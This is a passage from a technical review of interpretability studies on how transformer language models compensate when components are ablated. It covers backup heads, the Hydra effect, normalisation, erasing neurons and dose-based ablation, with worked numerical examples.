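| When a name mover copies "Mary" | Attends to "Mary" more | Attends to "Mary" less |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
| Head's contribution before and after ablation | −1.4, then 0 | 0, then +1.4 |
| Joint contribution with the name mover | 0.6, then 0 | 2.0, then 1.4 |

In both columns, the logit falls by 0.6 and self-repair is 1.4. But the pair with the negative head no longer supports "Mary" at all. The pair with the backup head keeps most of its support because the backup head adds new support.

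The contrast in attention comes from the weights. The researchers took 141 names and calculated how a name mover's copying each one would change each later head's attention to all 141. The copied name tended to rank near the top for negative heads and near the bottom for backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues likewise found that later heads tended to respond more strongly when the name movers' output fed more strongly into their query weights (a rank correlation of 0.82 over ten heads). They found no such relation for the key weights or for the weights that determine what a head copies. Both kinds of head therefore seem to respond by changing where they attend.

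They do not seem to respond to the same signal, though. One part of a name mover's output points along w, the vector for "Mary", and directly raises that word's logit. The rest is perpendicular to w and does not directly change the logit. If later heads responded only to the model's prediction of "Mary", only the first part should affect them.

The "Mary" part of the earlier heads' output hardly affects the backup heads. When the researchers froze normalisation and removed the "Mary" part of what the name movers and head 10.7 fed into the later heads' queries, most backup heads contributed about as much to the margin as before. In a separate test, the researchers added increasing amounts of head 9.9's output to the input from which a later head forms its query. The negative heads attended more to "Mary" as the amount grew, even when only the "Mary" part was added. Adding that part did not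 produce the expected steady fall in the backup heads' attention.

The negative heads depend on both parts of the name movers' output. When the researchers broke down head 10.7's preference for "Mary" over "John", the perpendicular part contributed slightly more than the "Mary" part. So the account in which the head reads the predicted word and suppresses it is incomplete even for head 10.7.

Backup heads respond little to the part of the name movers' output that carries the model's prediction of the name. This counts against the idea that they check whether the model is already predicting the right name and take over if it isn't. They must respond to something else in the name movers' output, but *Copy Suppression* does not identify it. One candidate is the "name needed" signal that Rushing and Nanda proposed.

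## The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the IOI sentences follow a handful of templates. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found self-repair in a model more than fifty times as large as it recalled facts. They had set out to automate ablation studies, which led them to compare two natural measures of a layer's importance, and they found that the two disagreed.

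### The experiment

The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and follows the design of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. Each of the 1,209 prompts gives a subject and a relation, and the model has to complete the fact. For example, it should follow "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball". The paper calls this collection CounterFact and credits it to Wang and colleagues, but Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced CounterFact in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They also released a separate file of true statements, which has 1,209 records according to Ahmad and colleagues, so the prompts may come from that file instead.

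For each prompt, the researchers calculated every layer's direct effect on the logit of the intact model's most likely next token. They treated each attention layer as one component, summing the outputs of its heads. They then applied resample ablation at the final token to each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn, using 15 other prompts and averaging the effects. Single replacements gave widely varying results, but on average they reduced the ablated layer's direct effect to about zero.

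Surprisingly, a layer's direct effect was usually larger than the damage done by ablating it, and the two measures were poorly correlated in all but the late layers. In early layers, the damage was larger than the direct effect, as one would expect of layers that work mainly through later ones. It was harder to explain why some layers pushed strongly towards the answer yet made little difference when removed.

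### How the later layers responded

To find out why the ablations did less damage than expected, the researchers measured every layer's direct effect again after each ablation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the top token. Layer 20's contribution also increased in the other example they discuss. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off.

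"The Hydra Effect" acknowledges in a footnote that the name doesn't quite fit. Sometimes only one layer grows in importance, and the logit still falls on average, whereas the mythical Hydra grew stronger with each cut. The name is also a little misleading because it suggests attention heads, and the experiment dealt only with whole layers.

Layer 20's contribution grew, but the other attention layers hardly changed. They may not have used the ablated layer's output. Alternatively, layer 20 may have supplied the information they would have taken from that output, in which case it would be replacing lost information as well as helping to maintain the logit. McGrath and colleagues point out that only more detailed experiments with several ablations at once could distinguish between these explanations.

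The MLP layers responded differently to the ablation. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top token, and they lowered it a lot when an attention layer had raised it a lot. After the ablation, they lowered it by less. The researchers call this erasure and suggest that it may be a form of memory management, in which later layers clear away what earlier ones wrote. Erasure resembles what head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small, except that MLP layers do the suppressing.

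### What the 92% and the 70% measure

The researchers call these first examples largely anecdotal, so they ablated each of the 64 attention and MLP layers on all 1,209 prompts. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and called this sum the compensatory effect. It is Rushing and Nanda's self-repair measure without the contribution from normalisation. For each attention layer, the researchers plotted the compensatory effect against the layer's direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line.

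The slope of such a line gives the share of the loss that later layers restore. The variance explained measures how closely the points follow the line, whatever its slope. If later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the line would explain 100% of the variance, though 90% of the loss would remain.

The best fit was at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance, so the response there was very predictable. The slope, which measures the share of the lost logit that later layers restored, was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation was typically incomplete. The slope means little for the earliest layers, which have almost no direct effect to restore. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an attention layer there contributed 2.0 to the logit of "baseball", ablating it would lower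 the logit by about 0.6.

The paper attributes the 92% to the Hydra effect, but it also reports that the balance between attention and MLP responses shifts with depth. When the researchers ablated early layers, changes in later attention layers played the larger part. By layer 22 the MLP response was considerably more predictive, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from the erasing MLP layers. The 92% therefore mainly shows that when attention layer 23 adds less to the top token, later MLP layers subtract less from it. Very little of it reflects attention layers taking over from one another.

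The 70% also combines two kinds of response, and the paper does not report how much each contributed. As in GPT-2 small, some components add new support for the answer, while others only suppress it less.

### Two toy functions and a third

The two responses correspond to the two choices of f in McGrath and colleagues' toy model, y = x + f(x, u), where the early part x normally equals u. They call f erasure when it equals −x, and self-repair when it equals 0 if x = u and u otherwise.

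The regression would give the same result for both functions. When x falls to zero, f rises by u in both, either from −u to 0 or from 0 to u, so a plot of many prompts with different values of u would show the same perfect line with a slope of one. The functions differ in the later part's contribution before the ablation, which is negative under erasure and zero under the self-repair function. This contribution was often negative in the late MLP layers, so erasure describes them reasonably well.

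The self-repair function is harder to justify as a description of the attention layers because it contains a check for damage. The condition "if x = u" compares what the early part produced with what it should have produced. The measurements show that attention layer 20 contributed more after the ablation, but not that it made this comparison. The researchers list what the compensating heads respond to as an open question.

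A function without any check can produce the same result. One example, which the paper does not consider, is f = u − x, in which one piece of the later network always adds u and another always subtracts x. When x equals u, the two pieces cancel and the later part seems inactive. When x is zero, u remains. The table adds a case that the experiment did not include, in which x falls only to half its usual value.

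| Later part | Output y when x = u | Output y when x = u/2 | Output y when x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = −x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f = 0 if x = u, otherwise u | u | 1.5u | u |
| f = u − x | u | u | u |

The function with the check overshoots after partial damage because it adds all of u while half of x remains. The function without the check gives the right output in all three cases. A full ablation can't distinguish the last two rows. Ahmad and colleagues raise this objection to single ablations in general.

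In a transformer, a later layer could easily get u without going through x. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Restoring the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name had a strong effect. If the Chinchilla model also stores facts about Honus Wagner at his name, an ablation at the final token of the prompt leaves them untouched, and a later attention layer can still copy "baseball" from there. That layer would need access to the name, but it wouldn't need information about whether layer 18 had been ablated.

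### What happens under partial disturbance

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, ran an experiment much like the missing middle column. They first compared what neighbouring layers write in undamaged models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to write partly against the layer just before it, with an average similarity of about −0.2. This is far from what chance would produce, since two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, would almost never reach even −0.1.

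They then scaled one layer's output in the next layer's input, in steps from zero to double its normal size. The next layer's opposition to that output grew almost linearly with the scale. When the earlier output was removed entirely, the similarity between it and the next layer's output became positive in some cases, most strongly in early layers, so the next layer wrote partly in the direction of what was missing.

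Neither of the two functions from the Hydra paper fits this well. A purely erasing layer would write nothing in that direction once the earlier output was gone, and a layer that detected damage should respond abruptly to the first small change. A gradual shift from opposing to supporting looks more like a weaker version of f = u − x. The comparison is loose because cosine similarity measures direction, not size. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and they suggest that the positive similarity may have a different cause from the ordinary opposition.

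The opposition also does not apply equally to everything a layer writes. The researchers approximated a layer's response to small changes in its input and looked at the fifty directions in which the previous layer had written most. The responses clustered around −1, where the next layer cancelled a change completely (f = −x), and around 0.5, where it added half as much again. A single toy function therefore cannot describe even one pair of neighbouring layers.

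This effect also does not fully explain self-repair. The researchers found no systematic opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, where backup heads and copy suppression both occur. Where the opposition does appear, it is clearest in the first two thirds of the network, while the erasing MLP layers in the Chinchilla model come late.

### Do late MLP layers erase in other models?

Several studies have found late layers that lower the scores of likely answers even when nothing is ablated. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens are most common in the final layers of all the models it covers. In Pythia models, the prediction sometimes becomes less certain towards the final layer, which suggests that some of these neurons reduce overconfidence. Erasure would then have a use in the intact model that is unrelated to repair.

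Erasure does not always help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that, in models counting characters, the right count was available in earlier layers but later layers suppressed it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last MLP layer alone removed about 8% of probability mass. If a researcher ablated a component that favoured a wrong count, a layer like this could just as well suppress that wrong count less.

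The closest parallel to the DeepMind result comes from *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studies factual questions with several right answers. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to itself, late MLP layers gave the answers higher logits than before. They suggest that the MLP layers may be compensating for the missing attention, though the logits would also rise if those layers had less to suppress.

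Late MLP layers do not always suppress the answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a late drop in support for an answer, which the researchers had expected MLP layers 28 to 35 to cause. When they patched the MLP outputs at the final token, they found no such suppressor, and layers 27, 28 and 31 increased support for the answer. The strong MLP response at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model may therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

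### One task and whole layers

Rushing and Nanda criticise the Hydra study for using a single data set and for ablating entire layers. The second problem reduces precision and also makes the results ambiguous, because a layer's direct effect is the sum of its heads' effects, which may oppose one another. In GPT-2 small, layer 10 contains four backup heads as well as head 10.7, which suppresses copied words. If researchers ablated layer 9 and saw layer 10 contribute more to the right name, they could not tell whether the backup heads had added support or head 10.7 had suppressed the name less. The increased contribution of attention layer 20 in the Chinchilla model is ambiguous in the same way, so even the attention half of the response might not consist of heads taking over.

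Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate these possibilities more carefully, although they use IOI sentences, not factual recall. They zeroed heads that retrieve the right name and split the repair into three parts: weaker copy suppression, changes in the remaining heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 and the remaining heads and MLP layers 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The 0.51 doesn't measure only new support, because it would also include the effect of an MLP layer that erases less.

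They also ran a test that the Hydra study lacks. After damaging the retrieval heads, they fixed the outputs of the heads that had responded most at their original values, to see how much worse the model did without that response. The table shows three of the six Pythia models they tested. All figures except the percentages are in logits, and a negative fall means the margin rose.

| | 410M | 6.9B | 12B |
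|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Fall in margin, all responses allowed | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Share of the loss restored | 108% | 32% | 32% |
| Fall with backup heads held fixed | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Fall with suppressing heads also held fixed | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.02 |

The 6.9B model, about the size of the Chinchilla model, restored only about a third of the loss, compared with 70% in the middle layers of the DeepMind experiment. The figures are not strictly comparable because the tasks, models and ablated parts differ, but they show that 70% restoration is not a general property of models with 7 billion parameters.

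Both kinds of response helped to preserve the margin. In the 12B model, holding the backup heads fixed reduced the margin by another 0.30 logits, even though the measured changes in all the remaining heads added up to only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in different heads may partly cancel in that sum. The compensatory effect in the Hydra study is a similar sum over whole layers, so a small total there could also result from large changes that offset one another.

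## Normalisation and erasing neurons across many models

The studies of GPT-2 small relied mostly on IOI sentences, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers while a model recalled facts. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. They found self-repair across several model families and sizes, and traced part of it to the step that divides the residual stream by its size.

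### Single heads on ordinary text

The text came from The Pile, a large public collection of varied writing used to train many open models. The models included GPT-2 small and medium, several Pythia models and Llama-7B. For Pythia-1B, the researchers used a million tokens. They applied resample ablation to one head at a time and calculated self-repair at each token.

A typical head contributes very little on most tokens, so an average over all the text would mostly reflect tokens with nothing to repair. The researchers therefore focused on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest. They also subtracted the average logit from every logit, so that a uniform shift would not be counted as repair of the correct token.

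Self-repair was common for heads in the later layers, but it was partial. Ablating a head usually lowered the logit, though by less than the head had contributed. The amount of self-repair varied widely between heads in the same layer. It also varied so much between tokens that on some of them the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

This variability is slight evidence against the idea that the network acts to preserve its answer, because a response aimed at replacing what was lost should not often exceed the loss. It doesn't refute the idea, since a crude thermostat also overshoots. The mechanisms provide better evidence.

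### How a division restores part of a logit

In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer process the same input in parallel, so a head in the last layer has no later component that could respond to its absence. Yet when such a head is ablated, the logit often falls by less than the head's direct effect.

The difference comes from normalisation. Let R be the final residual stream and S its measured size, so that the logit of the correct token is w·R/S. Ablating the head changes its output by ΔH, which changes the stream to R + ΔH and its size to S′. The direct effect changes by ΔDE = w·ΔH/S, because researchers calculate direct effects with the original S. The new logit is then

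w·(R + ΔH)/S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE).

Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Ablation usually makes the stream smaller, so S/S′ is usually a little above 1. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which the smaller divisor raises by 2% to 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair formula gives 0.29, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

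Now suppose the logit started at −5. Because the logits are centred, a negative logit means the model gave the correct word a below-average score. Removing the head's 0.5 leaves −5.5, which normalisation enlarges by the same 2% to −5.61. The logit has therefore fallen by 0.61, more than the 0.5 it would have lost without normalisation.

The table adds two further cases. All the figures are made up, and S/S′ is 1.02 throughout.

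| Original logit | Direct effect removed | New logit | Change in logit | Self-repair | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 | 14.79 | −0.21 | 0.29 | 58% |
| −5 | 0.5 | −5.61 | −0.61 | −0.11 | −22% |
| 15 | 2.0 | 13.26 | −1.74 | 0.26 | 13% |
| 15 | 0.2 | 15.10 | +0.10 | 0.30 | 148% |

In every row, self-repair is 2% of the logit that remains after the head is removed. The damage affects self-repair only by changing the size of the stream and the remaining logit. For the same S/S′, a head that contributed little can therefore appear to be repaired more completely than one that contributed a lot, and in the last row the repair exceeds the damage. Rushing and Nanda saw this with head 11.0 of Pythia-160M, where zeroing the head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. Because the head is in the last layer, only normalisation could have caused the increase.

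The rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it widens the gaps between them without changing their order. When S/S′ is 1.02, a gap of 10 logits grows to 10.2. On the Colosseum prompt, this increases the lead of whichever token is ahead after the ablation, whether that is "Italy" or "Spain". A process that protected the right answer would have to treat these two cases differently.

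### Why the stream usually shrinks

Geometry helps explain why removing a head tends to shrink the stream. If the head's output H is perpendicular to the sum of everything else in the stream, the stream's squared length is the sum of their squared lengths, and zeroing the head removes H's contribution. The stream grows only if H points substantially against the rest.

Mean ablation and resampling replace the output with another vector. The average of many outputs is usually shorter than a typical output, so mean ablation still tends to shrink the residual stream. A resampled output has roughly the normal length, so when the stream shrinks, it is mainly because the original output was better aligned with the rest of the stream than the replacement. Resampling should therefore shrink the stream least reliably.

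Rushing and Nanda's measurements follow this order. S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing a last-layer head could reduce the stream's norm by about 5%. In the first example above, a reduction of that size would bring the logit to about 15.26, higher than it was before the head was removed.

For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other two methods did, while for another head all three had similar effects.

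### What the 30% estimate measures

To estimate how much normalisation contributes to self-repair, the researchers subtracted the share due to later heads and MLP layers from the total and attributed the remainder to normalisation. This remainder averaged about 30% of the ablated head's original direct effect across many layers and models.

To get a usable average, the researchers kept only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Without these adjustments, tokens where the head had contributed almost nothing produced enormous percentages that dominated the average.

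The cap can raise or lower the average. If normalisation restores 40% of the loss on one token and adds 40% to the loss on another, the uncapped average is zero, but the capped average is 20%. The cap lowers the average when normalisation restores three times the loss on a token, because that token counts as only 100%. Rushing and Nanda say that their figure could partly reflect how often normalisation outweighs the head's direct effect. They call it a directional result, which shows that the mechanism exists and matters but doesn't measure it precisely.

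The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper's discussion describes it as a share of self-repair. If a head contributed 1.0 and self-repair restored 0.6, including 0.3 from normalisation, then normalisation would account for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues later gave an estimate of at most 4.5%, but their experiments swapped a signal for its opposite instead of deleting it, so their estimate doesn't correct the 30%.

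A different experiment supports the view that the rescaling is large. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, calculated the direct effect of each head in GPT-2 small in two ways. One holds S fixed, as self-repair studies do. The other subtracts the head's output from the final stream and recalculates S. The gap between the two results is exactly the repair that normalisation would produce if the head were zeroed and everything else stayed the same. Over 1,000 passages, the average size of this gap was 49% of the average size of the recalculated effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The average counts gaps in both directions and includes tokens on which a head hardly mattered, so the 49% does not mean that normalisation restores half of a typical loss.

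Baroni and colleagues also produced versions of the GPT-2 models in which the division uses a fixed number. They replaced the normalisation steps one by one and trained the model a little after each replacement. The gap is zero by construction in these models, which still predict text nearly as well as the originals. For the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the prediction error on one test set rose by only about 0.03. If varying the scale were an important safeguard for the models' answers, one would expect its removal to raise the error more, although the test used intact models, not damaged ones.

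### When the scale has a job

The models without a varying scale did have one consistent fault, overconfidence. This seems to be because some neurons, known as entropy neurons, work mainly by changing S. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that activating one of them made S much larger while leaving the ranking of possible next words largely unchanged. All the logits moved closer together, so the prediction became less certain.

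*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) tested this explanation by preventing the scale from changing. This did not significantly change the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons on the output, but it substantially changed the effect of six entropy neurons, and for some of them only a small part remained. Baroni and colleagues found that ablating three such neurons increased the prediction error of GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version with a fixed scale.

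Normalisation is therefore not always passive, because training can produce neurons that act through it. These neurons adjust the model's confidence in its prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. They can also make the self-repair formula misleading. Ablating an active entropy neuron lowers S and raises a high logit, and the formula counts the increase as self-repair even though the ablation removed almost no direct effect.

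Attention heads contain a second normalising step that can hide damage. The softmax function makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so when one weight falls, others must rise. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that assigns weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, which produces an output of 1. Suppressing attention to the first token moves its weight to the second, so the output is still 1. The output changes only if attention to both tokens is suppressed.

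Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and report that it occurred in all the models they tested. It happens inside a single head, so it is not the effect that Rushing and Nanda measured, but it has a similar limitation. Redistributing attention only helps when the tokens that gain it happen to carry the same information as the one that lost it. If the second token had carried the value 0, the output would have dropped from 0.5 to 0 despite the same shift of weight.

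### A few neurons that subtract less

Normalisation leaves much of the self-repair unexplained. It also does not account for most of the backup heads' response in GPT-2 small, which remained when Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation scale. Rushing and Nanda looked for another source of self-repair in the last MLP layer. McGrath and colleagues had observed erasure only in whole MLP layers, so Rushing and Nanda tried to identify the neurons responsible.

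The clearest example involves head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer. The researchers ablated this head and selected the 2% of tokens on which the MLP layer compensated most. For each token, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. This is the same released suppression seen earlier in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small.

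The MLP layer as a whole, by contrast, almost always raised the correct token's logit. Measuring the entire layer would have shown it raising the logit even more, which looks like new help for the answer. Only measuring individual neurons reveals that part of this change came from neurons lowering the logit less than before.

The researchers then repeated the test with one head in each of four models. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair restored at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The layer has 11,008 neurons, so if they had shared a complete repair equally, each would have restored less than 0.01% of the effect. A handful of neurons could often account for nearly all of the layer's repair.

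Such totals can mislead, as Rushing and Nanda point out, because they ranked the neurons afresh for each token. The top of a list of 11,008 changes will be positive even if the changes largely cancel overall, and the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's repair. They estimate that about 60% of the neurons hardly changed, while the other 40% changed by small amounts that mostly offset one another but were considerable when added up without regard to sign. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of 4,096 neurons made up about half of this unsigned total. A few neurons matter a great deal, but nobody has explained the many smaller changes in the others.

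In GPT-2 small and the two smaller Pythia models, the strongest repairers were mostly erasing neurons. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit on average. The others near the top must have been adding support or responding in some other way, so released suppression accounts for less of the repair in this model, the largest tested.

The neurons involved also changed with the text. For head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, the researchers took the tokens with the strongest self-repair and listed the ten neurons that contributed most to the repair at each one. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of these lists. If certain neurons were reserved for covering the loss of this head, they should have appeared much more often.

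Rushing and Nanda suggest that many of these neurons may be suppression neurons, which sit in late layers and lower the scores of particular groups of related words. If so, which neuron "repairs" the head depends on which words the head was promoting.

### Does erasing depend on what is erased?

Even without a repair goal, erasing could depend on the content being erased. Patrawala and colleagues found that the outputs of neighbouring layers often partly oppose each other. They interpreted this as "propose-and-reject", in which one layer adds features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. If that were right, losing the earlier layer would also remove the features that the later layer would have erased.

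Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) tested this interpretation in *Closed Gates Leak*. They replaced the earlier layer's output in the next layer's input with a random vector of the same length and measured how strongly the next layer opposed that vector. In six models where neighbouring layers clearly opposed each other, 55% to 70% of the cancellation would remain if the next layer opposed real outputs only as strongly as random vectors. In three models with weaker cancellation, the figure was 40% to 50%.

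Most of the rest also depended little on the particular text. In the six models, random vectors drawn to resemble the earlier layer's usual outputs were opposed nearly as strongly as the actual output. In a test on seven models, the next MLP layer opposed the parts of an output that improved the prediction about as strongly as the parts that harmed it, with a difference of no more than 2.5%. The test was sensitive enough to detect an artificial rejector that the researchers had added to remove a quarter of the most harmful parts.

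The cause was a detail of the MLP neurons in many recent models. Each neuron reads a number from the residual stream and multiplies it by the value of a gate. When the gate is closed, the usual gate functions give slightly negative values rather than zero, down to −0.28 for SiLU. If a neuron reads 2 and its closed gate gives −0.2, it writes −0.4 times its output vector. When that vector points in the direction the neuron reads from, the neuron weakens what it has read.

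Summed over thousands of neurons, these leaks dampen almost any input. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the negative gate values in one layer's MLP to zero, the average similarity between that layer's output and the previous layer's rose from −0.18 to −0.03 in one case and from −0.22 to +0.03 in another, so the opposition almost disappeared.

Damping of this sort produces something very like self-repair. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, removing the previous layer's output from an MLP layer's input made the layer write more in the missing direction, on average by about 30% of the missing output's length. Much of this would happen for a random vector too.

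The result shows that a later layer can systematically reverse part of what an earlier layer wrote, almost regardless of the content. It doesn't directly explain the erasing neurons, because it concerns directions in the residual stream in roughly the first two thirds of the network, while those neurons sit in the last layer and lower particular logits. The leak also cannot account for head 10.11, because GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates of this kind.

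### Why the researchers changed their minds

Normalisation made Rushing and Nanda doubt their early assumption that the repair was intentional. Part of the repair came from dividing by the length of a vector that ablations tend to shorten, and this division had nothing to do with preserving the model's answer.

They suggested more generally that, since training never shapes a network's behaviour in the artificial states that an ablation can create, an orderly response may be an accidental result of the network's arithmetic. They thought many reported cases of self-repair might be "just uninteresting consequences of throwing the model off-distribution", and that a few more discoveries like the one about normalisation might make this clear.

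Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation explains only part of self-repair, and they do not conclude that all of it is accidental. Because repair appears in so many models, they think it may reflect something general about how these networks compute. They tentatively propose that each layer reduces the error left by earlier layers, which would lead later components to fill some gaps without any of them being a dedicated backup.

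The case against purpose is also weaker for the erasing neurons than for normalisation, which cannot favour the right answer over a wrong one. An erasing neuron responds to what the residual stream contains, and its weights come from training, which rewards correct predictions.

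## Counterweights that were already at work before the damage

An erasing neuron can compensate for damage without any signal that something has failed, because it was already subtracting from a word's logit before the damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way. They tested this by replacing the usual all-or-nothing ablation with a disturbance whose size they could choose.

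### A true-or-false task

The main experiments use four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Each prompt gives a statement, asks whether it is true or false, and ends with "Answer:". The true statements come from the 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues released. The researchers made a false version of each by changing only the last part, for example from "baseball" to "hockey". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, leaving 478 to 598 pairs. The margin is the average logit of tokens such as "True" minus that of tokens such as "False", with the sign reversed for false statements, so a positive margin always means that the model favours the right verdict.

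The researchers looked at single neurons and similarly small pieces of attention heads and MLP layers. They call each piece a direction because it always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream. They used only the weights to pick 97 directions that strongly raise or lower the logits of words about truth and falsehood.

In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, had by far the most influence on the verdict. When the researchers replaced the core's activations with those from the partner statement, the margin fell by 53% to 57%. In Gemma, for example, the margins on a true statement and its false partner added up to 9.50 before the swap and 4.38 after it. The paper concludes that the core carries more than half of the effect, but the largest possible fall on this scale is 200%, since swapping everything in the model would turn 9.50 into −9.50.

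### Ablation as a dose

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. Ahmad and his co-authors describe any replacement value v by its dose, written λ:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one. The intact activation of 3 has a dose of +1, the midpoint a dose of 0, and the partner's activation of 1 a dose of −1. Values beyond the partner's have doses below −1.

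The usual ablation methods also have doses, but the researcher does not choose them. The table uses made-up activations and gives the dose for the true statement in each pair.

| Replacement value | Pair with activations 3 and 1 | Pair with activations 2.1 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | −20 |
| 2.2 (mean ablation) | +0.2 | +2 |
| 3 (resampled from another true statement) | +1 | +10 |
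| 1 (resampled from another false statement) | −1 | −10 |

In the first pair, zero ablation replaces the signal with its opposite at twice the strength. Resampling may leave the signal unchanged or completely reverse it, depending on which statement supplies the value. The doses are much larger in the second pair because its two activations are so close together. Every sign flips on the false statement of each pair, so a zero that counts as −2 on one statement counts as +2 on the other.

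Real doses vary widely too. In the four models, the dose from mean ablation was close to neutral on average but reached a size of 5.1 on some pairs. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating name mover 9.9 gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of pairs of IOI sentences, and mean-ablating name mover 9.6 did so on 40%.

### A line with two numbers

To measure a later direction's contribution at a given dose, the researchers set the core to that dose and recorded the margin. They then replaced the later direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall, E, is positive if the direction was supporting the right verdict and negative if it was opposing it. E is a total effect, so the method also works for directions well before the last layers.

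The paper's central claim is that, for doses between −1 and +1, the contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The number "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is the slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

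The contribution is own + γ in the intact model and own at the neutral dose, so removing the core's signal changes it by −γ. If the direction is a counterweight, this change is a gain, and a researcher who ablated the core once would call it repair.

If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would instead stay at its resting level as the dose fell from +1, then rise once the dose passed some threshold.

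### The two numbers for one neuron

Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma, which the paper writes as L38.n7088, raises the logits of words like "wrong". The main text gives its contribution as going from −2.1 to +3.9. The detailed results show that the second figure belongs to a dose of −7, far outside the range in which the law is supposed to hold:

| Dose | True statements | False statements | Sum |
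|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −1.420 | −0.715 | −2.135 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | +0.474 | +0.613 | +1.087 |
| −3 | +1.060 | +2.202 | +3.262 |
| −7 | +1.215 | +2.727 | +3.942 |

The first two rows are enough to work out a line for the sum:

own = (−2.135 + 1.087) / 2 = −0.52

γ = (−2.135 − 1.087) / 2 = −1.61

Treating −2.1 and +3.9 as the two ends of the valid range would give a slope of −3.0 and an own value of +0.9, which has the wrong sign. The correct line predicts a contribution of 10.8 at a dose of −7, nearly three times the measured value, because the response levels off once the reversed signal becomes unnaturally strong.

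The researchers also fitted their own line to the neutral dose, with one slope for both kinds of statement. The slope is −0.73 for each kind, or −1.45 for the sum. For true statements in the intact model, the line predicts a contribution of −1.06, but the measured value is −1.42.

Since "own" is negative, the neuron still opposes the right verdict when the core is neutral. It starts to support that verdict only at a dose of about −0.3, when the core already favours the wrong answer. A neuron that always pushes against the core will push towards the right answer once the core is reversed, whether or not anything in the network has detected an error. This push can be substantial. With the core reversed, swapping this neuron as well cut Gemma's margin on true statements from 1.55 to 1.08.

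Zero and mean ablation could not produce this reversal. Both set the core to the same value on true and false statements, so later directions lose its information but do not receive the opposite information. After either one, L38.n7088 would only oppose the verdict less strongly.

### How well the line fits

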